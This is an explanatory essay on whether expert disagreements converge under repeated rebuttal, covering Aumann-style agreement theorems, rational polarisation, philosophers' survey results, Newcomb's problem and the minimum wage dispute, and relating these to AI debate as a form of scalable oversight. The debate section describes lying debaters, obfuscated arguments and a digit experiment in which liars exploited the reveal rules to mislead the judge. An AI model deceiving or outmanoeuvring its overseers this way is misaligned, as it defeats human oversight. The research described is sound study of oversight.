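# Do expert disputes converge under repeated written rebuttal, and what follows for debate-based AI oversight

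## What convergence means, and what AI debate asks of a judge

Experts who disagree often answer each other in print, sometimes for decades, and readers have to decide who was right. AI debate adapts this arrangement to supervise AI systems. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. The method is one attempt at scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as helping a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model.

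For a disputant (a person or AI system arguing for a position), repeated rebuttal might succeed by winning the other side over. For the judge (the person, panel or model that reads the exchange and decides), it succeeds if the judge ends up closer to the truth. Evidence about whether rebuttal persuades disputants is often poor evidence about whether it helps judges.

### Four ways an exchange can end

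Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge can carry a heavier load. Ana puts the probability at 80% and Ben at 30%. They write to each other for several rounds, and in each round both get one turn, in which they can answer what the other has said. Convergence means that their positions move closer together, whether or not they end up near the truth. If the bridge can carry the load, they converge on the truth if both finish near 95%, and on an error if both finish near 10%. Entrenchment means that they stay at 80% and 30% or move further apart, for example to 95% and 10%.

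The usual measure is the gap between the stated probabilities. Ana and Ben start 50 points apart and finish anywhere from 0 to 85 points apart. The gap can be computed without knowing whether the bridge is sound, which makes it convenient for studying live disputes, but it can't show whether Ana and Ben are getting closer to the truth. It is close to zero whether both are right or both are wrong, and it stays the same when both move by the same amount in the same direction. If Ana goes to 95% and Ben to 45%, the gap is still 50 points, although each is 15 points closer to the truth.

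A judge has to be measured differently, by the share of correct verdicts over many questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. One verdict on one bridge gives almost no estimate of that share. The share also needs a baseline, either the same judge working without help or, more usually, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. A judge may do better after a debate simply because informed parties have supplied facts. A consultant supplies facts too, so the difference between debate and consultancy comes closer to isolating what the opposition adds.

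Prosecution and defence lawyers normally end a trial as far apart as they began, and the jury can still reach the right verdict. Conversely, two advisers who settle their differences in private may give their client one confident but wrong recommendation and no objections to weigh.

### Agreement among ideal reasoners

According to one body of theory, disagreement between Bayesian agents should not survive an honest exchange. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for every possible state of the world, and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The revised probability is the posterior. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

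Common knowledge requires that both people know the two posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann gives a small example in which two people know each other's posteriors and still disagree. The first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. They can still disagree because the second person cannot rule out that the first is unsure of the second's posterior.

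In the proof, each person's evidence leaves a set of states that the person cannot tell apart, called an evidence set. Let P be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the two, and let A be the disputed event. P divides into the first person's evidence sets P₁, P₂ and so on. Because the first person's posterior for A is common knowledge, it must be the same number q₁ in each of these sets. So p(A ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ · p(Pⱼ) for each j, and adding these up gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P). The same addition over the second person's evidence sets gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P), so q₁ = q₂.

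Aumann uses a coin of unknown bias to illustrate how two people could get to that point. Both start out thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has made a number of tosses unknown to the other, a single announcement may not settle the matter, because neither knows how much evidence lies behind the other's figure. In that case they have to revise their figures and announce them again.

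Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this back-and-forth always reaches agreement in a finite number of steps if the two share a prior and each can receive only finitely many different pieces of evidence. They also showed that for any number n, there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting estimates for n−1 steps and then agree at the nth. With each repetition, the parties can rule out evidence that would have changed the other's estimate by now, though an onlooker would see a stalemate.

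That leaves open whether the conversation might take impossibly long. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that it need not, contrary to the conjecture the paper began with. Two agents can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1−δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is on the order of a thousand messages, each of which can be as short as two bits. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know. However, it does not count the computation behind each message, and Aaronson describes the paper's procedure for agents with limited computing power as not yet practical.

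Real conversations differ from this in a way that is easy to test. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. Aaronson asks what Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be. Most people would guess 10% or 15%. But if the two are Bayesians with a common prior, she must expect 90% on average, because her announcement has told him everything her evidence implies about the question, and he will move up or down from there only because of what he knows himself. *We Can't Foresee to Disagree*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, builds a version of Aumann's theorem on this point, partly because conversations may rarely end with everyone sure that nobody has changed their mind. Such agents can never publicly foresee whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own, whereas people in real disputes routinely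 can.

### Agreement without accuracy

None of these theorems guarantees that the parties end up right. Aaronson writes that whether the agents' expectations "agree with external reality is irrelevant" to this analysis, and points out that two agents who ignored all their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages.

*Agreeing to Disagree*, Bonanno and Nehring's (1997) survey of the literature that followed Aumann, gives a less contrived example. Two scientists initially assign a false claim a probability of 75%. Each runs a different experiment, after which the first scientist is at 12/14, or 86%, and the second at 15/21, or 71%. They exchange these figures, and each uses the other's number to rule out one possible law of nature, which brings them to 7/9 and 15/17. They exchange again, and the second scientist rules out one more possibility and joins the first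 at 7/9. Both now give the false claim a probability of 78%, slightly more than before the experiments. Neither has made a mistake. Between them they have narrowed seven possible laws to two, and the true one is the less likely of the pair. People can therefore reach agreement honestly and follow the evidence correctly, yet still favor a false claim because the evidence favors it.

People can also agree without reaching the belief their combined evidence would support. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the simplest case. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private, and the question is whether the two results match. Both say 1/6 before rolling and 1/6 afterward, whatever they rolled, and this is common knowledge. They agree but have learned nothing from each other, although "I rolled a six" would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, with probability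 1, agents who exchange posteriors move in a single step to the belief they would have reached by pooling their evidence, so such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. The review's second example suggests that this result is of little help to people. If the dice are very slightly loaded, so that the faces come up with chances of 16.4%, 16.5% and so on, a stated probability of 16.4% identifies the roll exactly, but a probability rounded to the nearest five percentage points reveals nothing about it. For human disputants, stating the reasons probably matters a good deal more than stating the number.

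Agreement does bring accuracy under a certain condition. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that if agents' evidence satisfies a property called "rectangle substitutes", running Aaronson's protocol to a fine enough tolerance also makes them accurate, meaning close to what they would believe with all their evidence pooled. Roughly, one party's evidence must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. Two dice rolls violate the condition badly, since neither is worth anything without the other but together they are decisive. Two witnesses to the same accident probably satisfy it. The results for decisions are more mixed. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree, and shows that the value of acting on that agreement decays exponentially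 as the problem requires more communication. Even the favourable results measure accuracy against the pooled evidence, so they don't rule out the kind of error the two scientists made.

### How reasonable people move apart

Without a common prior, agreement is no longer assured, even among careful people who read the same things. Suppose two readers start at even odds on a claim and read the same three independent reports. The first thinks each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The second thinks each report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, each reader updates on a report by multiplying their current odds by the report's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

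| Reports read | First reader | Second reader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 0 points |
| 1 | 4 to 1 for (80%) | 2 to 1 against (33%) | 47 points |
| 2 | 16 to 1 for (94%) | 4 to 1 against (20%) | 74 points |
| 3 | 64 to 1 for (98%) | 8 to 1 against (11%) | 87 points |

Both readers have done the arithmetic correctly, and a fourth report of the same sort would drive them further apart. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which requires them to share a prior about both the claim and how the reports relate to it. They share only the prior about the claim, so adding more reports is the wrong remedy. The crux, the point that would change at least one reader's mind if settled, is why a report of this kind should count for or against the claim.

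Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when such a split is possible between people who disagree about much less. In one example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white. The general result concerns people who agree on how all the relevant factors are connected and differ only in their starting beliefs about them. If the evidence depends only on the disputed hypothesis, it must move both people in the same direction. If another factor also affects the evidence, as the colour each player has does in the chess example, they can move in opposite directions. If the same evidence can rationally bring two people together by moving one up and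 the other down, it can also rationally drive them apart.

Jern and colleagues' main target was the most cited experiment on the subject, by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they do not. Afterwards the supporters reported a stronger belief in deterrence and the opponents a weaker one. The experimenters attributed this to biased processing, but Jern and colleagues showed how it could happen without bias. In their example, Alice gives deterrence a probability of 80% but suspects that most experts disagree with her, and that when the experts are wrong their prejudices distort the research. She therefore has a principled reason to discount the unfavourable study. With the probabilities in their model, reading one study on each side takes her from 80% to about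 88%, while Bob, her mirror image, goes from 20% to about 12%. They do not claim that the participants in 1979 actually reasoned like this, only that the data cannot exclude it. When they simulated models whose structure permits divergence, drawing the probabilities at random, it appeared in only roughly 5% to 12% of trials.

However, as Dorst stresses in *Rational Polarization*, standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's present opinion to match their best estimate of their own future rational opinion. The first reader in the table can rationally end at 98%, but could not rationally have known beforehand that reading would raise the figure, because then their starting figure should already have been higher. The models of Jern and colleagues therefore cannot justify the polarisation of someone who can predict that another year of argument will leave them surer of their own side. Dorst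 thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational if we give up some of the standard assumptions.

Later work has found that people polarise considerably less often than the 1979 finding suggested. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to test how general the finding was, and did see polarisation on capital punishment in people's reports of how their own attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, an article in *Psychological Science*, counts people as genuinely polarised only if they move from a moderate view to an extreme one, not if they start with no view and acquire a moderate one. It found that polarisation in this sense occurred but was infrequent.

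The most thorough test is *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020). It reports three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, in which people were randomly assigned the information they received. The death penalty experiment followed the 1979 procedure. People mostly moved toward the information they received or did not move. A video in favour of a higher minimum wage raised the hourly minimum that Democrats preferred by about $1.51 and the one Republicans preferred by about $0.80, after adjustment for background characteristics. A video against it lowered these amounts by $1.38 and $1.05 respectively. The one hint of backlash, among people to whom gun control mattered little, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

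This is good evidence that contrary information doesn't generally backfire. It is weaker evidence about rebuttal, because nobody in these experiments had to answer an opponent or defend a published position. Also, when people on both sides of a dispute move in the same direction, that does little to close the gap between them.

Exchange between people can itself keep a dispute from converging. Heinzelmann and Hartmann (2022), in *Deliberation and confidence change*, model someone who states a view, expects serious objections and hears none. Under fairly mild conditions, that person should become more confident in both the view and their own reliability. The same seems likely for a disputant who expects a strong rebuttal and receives one that looks weak. If both sides find each other's replies weak, both become more confident. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, found a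 related effect in the laboratory. Their subjects had enough information to agree but kept disagreeing, because they discounted information that reached them through other people's actions, though not the same sort of information when they saw it directly. Aumann's argument depends entirely on people treating each other's opinions as evidence, and these subjects discounted that evidence.

### Whether persistent disagreement is honest

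In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) define an honest disagreement as one in which the disputants respect each other's relevant abilities and take each other's stated opinions to be sincere best estimates of the truth. They find that most of the ways real people fall short of Aumann's assumptions matter little. His result still holds if people are unsure they have understood each other, or if they have many biases, so long as some part of them tries to correct for those biases. The assumption of a common prior, however, does matter.

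Cowen and Hanson suggest that the difference in priors behind ordinary disputes is each person's belief, held without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Combined with random influences on what each person thinks first, this belief would produce endless stubborn disagreements. Yet people readily criticise self-serving belief in others. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest in the sense that the disputants break a standard they hold others to, and that self-deception keeps them from noticing.

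Much depends on whether differing priors can be reasonable. Some say they can't, because if upbringing or chance gave John and Mary different priors, John has no obvious ground for preferring his own. Others treat a prior as something like a taste, with no underlying reasons to criticise. Aumann noticed that people who respect one another still disagree strongly about probabilities, and that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in weighing evidence. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic, and add that people often fail to reach consensus even after sharing and discussing all the relevant information they can easily communicate.

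"Dishonest" is arguably too strong a word for a failing that people don't notice in themselves. Either way, if unsupported self-regard can keep a dispute going indefinitely, a judge can learn very little about who is right from a disputant's refusal to change position.

### The debate proposal

The idea of using such an exchange to supervise AI comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. The paper starts from the problem that people train AI systems partly by judging what the systems do, but some answers are too complicated for a person to judge unaided. In the simplest version of the game, two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses,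 and each trains by playing against copies of itself. The debate is mainly for training, and afterwards the system can give its opening answer without one.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle and leaves out all other considerations about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues argue that when both players are strong, this single line is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as a novice can learn from one game between two Go masters which of them is probably better.

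*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) depends on a central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent's best policy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because a lie gives the opponent something to expose. The paper treats the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It could fail, for instance, when an agent makes an obfuscated argument, a long one containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. Formal guarantees, such as those in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), come from complexity theory and apply to idealised versions of the game.

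The original evidence was a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. When the liar did not have to commit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. The players could not fake a pixel, which makes lying much harder than it is in prose. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered fairly evenly, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Liars could exploit the rule that players reveal only the bright parts of an image, which left the honest player unable to show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

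Irving and colleagues worried about human judges in particular, because if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, conceded that people might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed facts are too hard for them or because they believe what they want to believe. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as open questions whether the central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

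The proposal needs the judge to be right but doesn't need the debaters to agree, and it discourages them from agreeing during the debate. If Alice answers Alaska, hears the case for Bali, and says "wait, Hawaii", she has abandoned her answer and should lose. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural in human discussion, where people are supposed to learn from each other as they talk. Any agreement will come at the outset, since the rules let both debaters give the same answer and a well-trained pair may have nothing to dispute. The digit experiment ruled out even that by making one player lie. The players ended every game as far apart as they had started, and the judge still did far better than it had with random pixels.

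## Philosophers' answers to long-standing questions, 2009 to 2020

Academic philosophers rarely settle questions by experiment. They publish arguments, colleagues publish objections, and the replies can go on for decades. If written rebuttal were enough to make experts agree, it should have done so in philosophy. Two surveys taken eleven years apart give some idea of whether it has.

### Two surveys of the profession

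In late 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers Survey, asking academic philosophers 30 questions, including whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. They approached 1,972 faculty members at 99 institutions, and 931 (47%) responded, according to *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), a blog post about the results. Most of the institutions were in English-speaking countries, where analytic philosophy is the dominant tradition in philosophy departments, and Bourget and Chalmers chose the others for their strength in that tradition. Each question had two to four answers, and respondents could accept one, lean toward one, or say that they did neither.

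Bourget and Chalmers asked the same 30 questions again in 2020, along with 70 new ones. They wrote to 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Because this was a much broader group, they based comparisons with 2009 on 100 departments chosen by similar criteria, mainly their standing in a ranking of doctoral programmes. Of the 2,407 philosophers in these departments, 648 (27%) took part. The response rate was lower than in 2009, so a small shift could reflect who replied rather than a change in views. Separate figures for the people who answered in both years largely avoid that problem.

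Raw percentages can still mislead, because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers, and the comparison counts such responses as "other". Support for classical logic fell from 52% to 40% in the matched departments, but support for non-classical logic rose only from 15% to 17%. Bourget and Chalmers therefore calculated a swing, which is the change in an answer's support minus the average change across all the listed answers. When there are two answers, the swing is half the change in one answer's lead over the other.

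| Leading answer in 2020 | Matched departments, 2009 to 2020 | Swing | Same people, 2009 to 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no God | 72.8% to 74.2% | +1.8 | 78.6% to 77.2% | −1.0 |
| The mind is physical | 56.5% to 57.4% | +1.1 | 61.1% to 59.3% | −1.2 |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1% to 62.8% | +3.5 | 60.8% to 62.0% | +2.6 |
| There are objective moral truths | 56.4% to 59.9% | +2.7 | 54.9% to 56.4% | +2.2 |
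| Abstract objects, such as numbers, exist | 39.3% to 37.2% | −0.6 | 37.1% to 39.5% | +3.9 |
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | 31.4% to 31.2% | +0.5 | 35.0% to 33.5% | 0.0 |

In the matched departments, the largest swing on any question was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for "knowing" something are the same in every conversation. Among people who answered in both years, most swings were below 2 points. Physicalists, who hold that the mind is physical, led their opponents in the matched departments by 29 points in 2009 and 32 in 2020. At that pace, their lead would take more than two centuries to reach 80 points.

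These are net figures, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. If thirty people stopped believing in abstract objects and thirty others started, the net change would be zero. Some of the change probably came from hiring and retirement rather than persuasion. Belief in a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience) rose from 71.1% to 74.8% in the matched departments but fell from 73.9% to 71.5% among the people who answered twice.

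### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, one of the 30 questions, shows unusually clearly how a dispute can survive good arguments on both sides. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the player's choice. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The player knows all of this.

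The case for taking one box rests on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictions are right 99% of the time, someone who takes only the opaque box has a 99% chance of getting the million, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Someone who takes both boxes has a 1% chance of the million plus a certain $1,000, for an expected $11,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box has the higher expected payoff when p × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000. This is true for any p above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

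Two-boxers reply that the player's choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Taking both yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box holds the million ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or is empty ($1,000 instead of nothing). A friend who could see inside the opaque box would therefore always advise taking both.

One-boxers ask why, if two-boxers are so rational, they nearly always leave with only $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that the million was never available to a rational player. They add a counterexample in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, but quitting would not remove it, so someone who enjoys smoking has no medical reason to stop. Yet the one-boxers' way of calculating seems to recommend stopping. Some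 one-boxers respond that smokers who notice their own craving already have this evidence, and that lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. Their opponents doubt that people always know their own motives so well.

The two sides disagree about whether a rational person should weigh outcomes by how likely they are given the choice (evidential decision theory) or only by what the choice would bring about (causal decision theory). No experiment could decide between them, because they expect the same results. Both agree, for example, that if a thousand people played, the one-boxers would leave with nearly all the money.

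In 2020, 39% of the philosophers who answered the question about Newcomb's problem favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and the rest gave some other answer. *2020 philpapers survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 73% of the 48 specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. That is a large difference from philosophers overall, even with so few specialists. But among the philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the lead for two boxes did not grow.

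The specialists may have come to favour taking both boxes because they understand the arguments better, but they may also have entered the field with that view or learned it from their teachers. A specialist majority can therefore be misleading. In philosophy of religion, for example, 78% of the specialists who took a side on God's existence in 2020 were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Much of that gap probably arose because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

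### Why the arguments do not settle the questions

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2015) argues that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions of their subject. By "large" he means as much as in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period. He measures convergence on the questions that were big at the start of the period, since people tend to call a current question big partly because they disagree about it.

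Chalmers compares two famous lists of problems, because nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and had come close on hardly any. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two fields, because Hilbert was proposing work for researchers and Russell was introducing beginners to old puzzles.

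Chalmers's immediate explanation is that an opponent can nearly always resist a philosophical argument by denying one of its premises, without giving up too much. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that few of their colleagues will dispute. Philosophers can use the same axioms and observations, but they need further premises to reach a philosophical conclusion, and these are usually about as controversial as the conclusion. Chalmers says that philosophers who meet an argument against their own view sometimes work backwards from the conclusion they reject to find a premise to deny.

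He calls the usual result "sophisticated disagreement". Utilitarians, for instance, hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics object that this would permit a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Some utilitarians reply that doctors should follow ordinary moral rules, because people who do so produce better consequences overall. The objection defeats a crude version of the theory but not this more careful one.

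Chalmers thinks philosophers are better at agreeing on what is false, and his standard example is the thesis that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose well-supported beliefs are true only by luck, and most philosophers concluded that such people lack knowledge. Yet in 2020, 24% of respondents to a survey question about knowledge still accepted or leaned toward the old definition. Some may have had a refined version in mind, although the survey offered "other analysis" as a separate answer. If that many were unpersuaded by such a well-known refutation, Chalmers may have understated how easily people can deny a premise.

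Chalmers accepts that this explanation is fairly shallow and considers seven deeper ones, several of which can be tested against Newcomb's problem. One is that disputants talk past each other. Part of the argument may be about the word "rational", but the two sides would still take different boxes after agreeing on a definition. Another is professional or emotional attachment, but nobody's religion or politics depends on the answer to Newcomb's problem, and scientists have careers and egos too. A third is that philosophical questions are far removed from data. That fits Newcomb's problem well, although Chalmers notes that much of theoretical science is also remote from data. He also considers whether some questions have no objective answer, and whether human psychology or evolution left people poorly equipped for philosophy. He thinks all seven explanations may be partly right, but that even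 together they don't explain what makes philosophical questions special.

Prior commitment also affects whether arguments persuade people. Chalmers has the impression that he and Andy Clark won over more people with their argument that a notebook can be part of someone's mind than he did with his arguments against physicalism, because fewer people had a firm view about notebooks. This is one philosopher's sense of his own influence, but it suggests that an uncommitted reader may respond to arguments that leave the disputants unmoved.

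### Solved problems, departed problems and the wrong ideal

Stoljar (2017), in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, replies that philosophers do solve problems but fail to notice, because they give new problems the old names. Descartes's argument that the mind could not be material assumed that matter is nothing more than extension in space. Later scientists and philosophers concluded that matter is something that fills space and that its nature is an open question, which removed Descartes's reason for thinking that matter could not think. Similarly, Hume's argument that it is irrational to predict the future from the past assumed that the premises of a rational inference must logically guarantee its conclusion, which hardly any philosopher now believes.

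In both cases, Stoljar says, three plausible claims could not all be true, and people resolved the conflict by giving up the one that too narrowly limited what can be true or reasonable. Stoljar regards today's debate about consciousness as a successor problem because it does not depend on Descartes's idea of matter. Similarly, historians who explain the Second World War by the First have made progress even though they must now explain the First.

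This is a good answer to anyone who thinks philosophical argument achieves nothing, but a weaker one to Chalmers, who already accepts that philosophers converge on smaller claims and rule out particular views. Someone who wants to know whether the mind is physical will learn from Stoljar that one famous argument against the view that it is fails, but philosophers remain divided 57% to 26% on the question itself.

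Another reply is that solved questions leave philosophy. Williamson (2005) notes in *Timothy Williamson* that a philosopher can challenge an assumption behind any solution and still count as doing philosophy, so progress tends to create new disciplines that tolerate less dissent, such as logic. Physics and psychology also grew out of philosophy. On this view, the survey covers only the questions that remain in philosophy and gives too bleak a picture of what inquiry can do. However, the other questions left when people found experiments or formal methods for answering them, so their departure is little evidence that rebuttal alone resolves disputes. The new fields have also not always taken over the biggest questions; psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind relates to the body.

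Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, questions whether philosophers should want to converge. She compares two enormous imaginary communities of philosophers that last for centuries. Members of the first agree about what we can know and how we should live, and argue only over details, while members of the second never agree for long about anything important. The first community seems defective to Helton, even if nobody has suppressed dissent and its members reached agreement through good arguments. She concludes that either convergence is a sign that something has gone wrong, or our present methods are too crude to produce philosophical knowledge, however skillfully we use them.

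Helton acknowledges that not everyone shares the intuition, and gives a second argument for the same conclusion, which is that it is hard to imagine such a community agreeing for good reasons. That difficulty may only reflect our experience of philosophers so far. Neither of her alternatives is very reassuring for a judge who has to choose an answer.

### What an observer should conclude

Condorcet's jury theorem gives an outsider some reason to follow the majority. If each member of a group judges independently and is right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than a single member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In a group of 101, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each member is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

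Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that we have no good reason to think philosophers are on the favourable side of that line. People tend to gather and weigh evidence in ways that protect what they already believe, and intelligence does not seem to prevent this. Philosophers' reliability on a question therefore depends heavily on whether they happened to start with the right answer. Smith cites the 1979 death penalty experiment, among other sources, but the argument needs only the weaker finding that people judge evidence more favourably when it supports their views, not the finding that they polarise.

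Smith thinks agreement may mean more on abstract questions, because few people bring strong convictions to them. Newcomb's problem seems to be such a question, so the specialists' preference for two boxes is somewhat more informative than the theism of philosophers of religion. But Smith warns that students can absorb a view from their department before they know the evidence. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his Oxford contemporaries accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. If the forty-eight specialists learned from a few influential teachers, they may hold far fewer than forty-eight independent opinions.

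Philosophers have written about how people should respond when others who are equally able and informed disagree with them. David Christensen, who defends a conciliatory view, imagines two friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that if they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident in their own answer. Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view, on which people should believe what the evidence and arguments support. Someone who has weighed these correctly need not become less confident just because an equally able colleague has misjudged them. Kelly later gave colleagues' opinions some weight, alongside the original evidence.

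The bill is a demonstrable question, meaning that people can recognise the correct answer once they see it. The friends can use a calculator, and they know each other's record from earlier bills. If two advisers with independent errors are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and they disagree, an observer with no prior view should give each answer a probability of 50%. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the observer should give the better adviser's answer a probability of 73%. Nobody can do this calculation for decision theorists, because nobody has an answer key to check how often they are right.

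Kelly's view is also of little help to the observer. It lets people who have weighed the arguments correctly keep their position, but an outsider can hardly tell whether they have done so themselves. On Newcomb's problem, the survey seems to justify little more than a slight lean toward two boxes. The stalemate does not prove that either side is being unreasonable. In 2020, 70% of the philosophers who answered accepted that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, a possibility the agreement theorems rule out by assuming that everyone has the same prior.

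### What a judge could learn from a perfect exchange

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a test of philosophical arguments that closely resembles AI debate. As Chalmers describes it, an argument succeeds if it would convince an audience of ideal reasoners who start out undecided, even when an ideal opponent argues against it. Chalmers thinks the record of human disagreement can't show that philosophical arguments fail this test, because humans are too far from ideal. He also proposes an easier test, which an argument passes if it would persuade every undecided person who is competent by human standards. Few arguments for positive philosophical conclusions seem to pass, since the ablest philosophers disagree about as much as the rest.

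A judge who followed a flawless debate about Newcomb's problem would learn that both calculations are correct, that the one-boxers' wealth does not settle the matter, and which principle of choice each answer requires. The judge would still have to decide which principle to give up, and the debaters would have no further facts to offer. Two careful judges could therefore read the same transcript and reach opposite verdicts without either having missed anything.

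Question order could also affect philosophers' answers. The 2020 survey asked about diverting a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people onto a track where it would kill one. Among philosophers who took a side, 89% favoured diverting it if they saw this question before one about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and 78% did if they saw it after. This happened even though the respondents were professionals who had probably known the question for years. Bourget and Chalmers found no such effect in nine other related pairs of questions, so it may be unusual.

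If a judge has to name a winner on questions like these, their choice will mostly show which premise they found more natural before the debate. They would convey more of what the debate taught them by giving a conditional verdict, such as that a player in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes if only the effects of a choice matter.

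## The minimum wage dispute and published rebuttals in science

Labour economists can usually test their premises against data, which philosophers seldom can. Some labour economists have still argued in print since the early 1990s about whether minimum wages reduce employment. The simplest theory predicts that they do, because employers buy less labour when it becomes more expensive. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* summarises the sceptics' argument that employers with market power may be underpaying their workers, in which case forcing them to pay more need not reduce employment.

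Both sides usually report an employment elasticity. An elasticity of −0.2 means that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by about 2%.

### Fast-food restaurants in two states

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while the minimum in neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the increase and again about eight months later. Counting two part-timers as one full-time worker, the average New Jersey restaurant grew from 20.4 workers to 21.0, and the average Pennsylvania restaurant shrank from 23.3 to 21.2. If employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, the wage increase added the difference between these two changes, which was 2.76 workers per restaurant before rounding, or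 13%.

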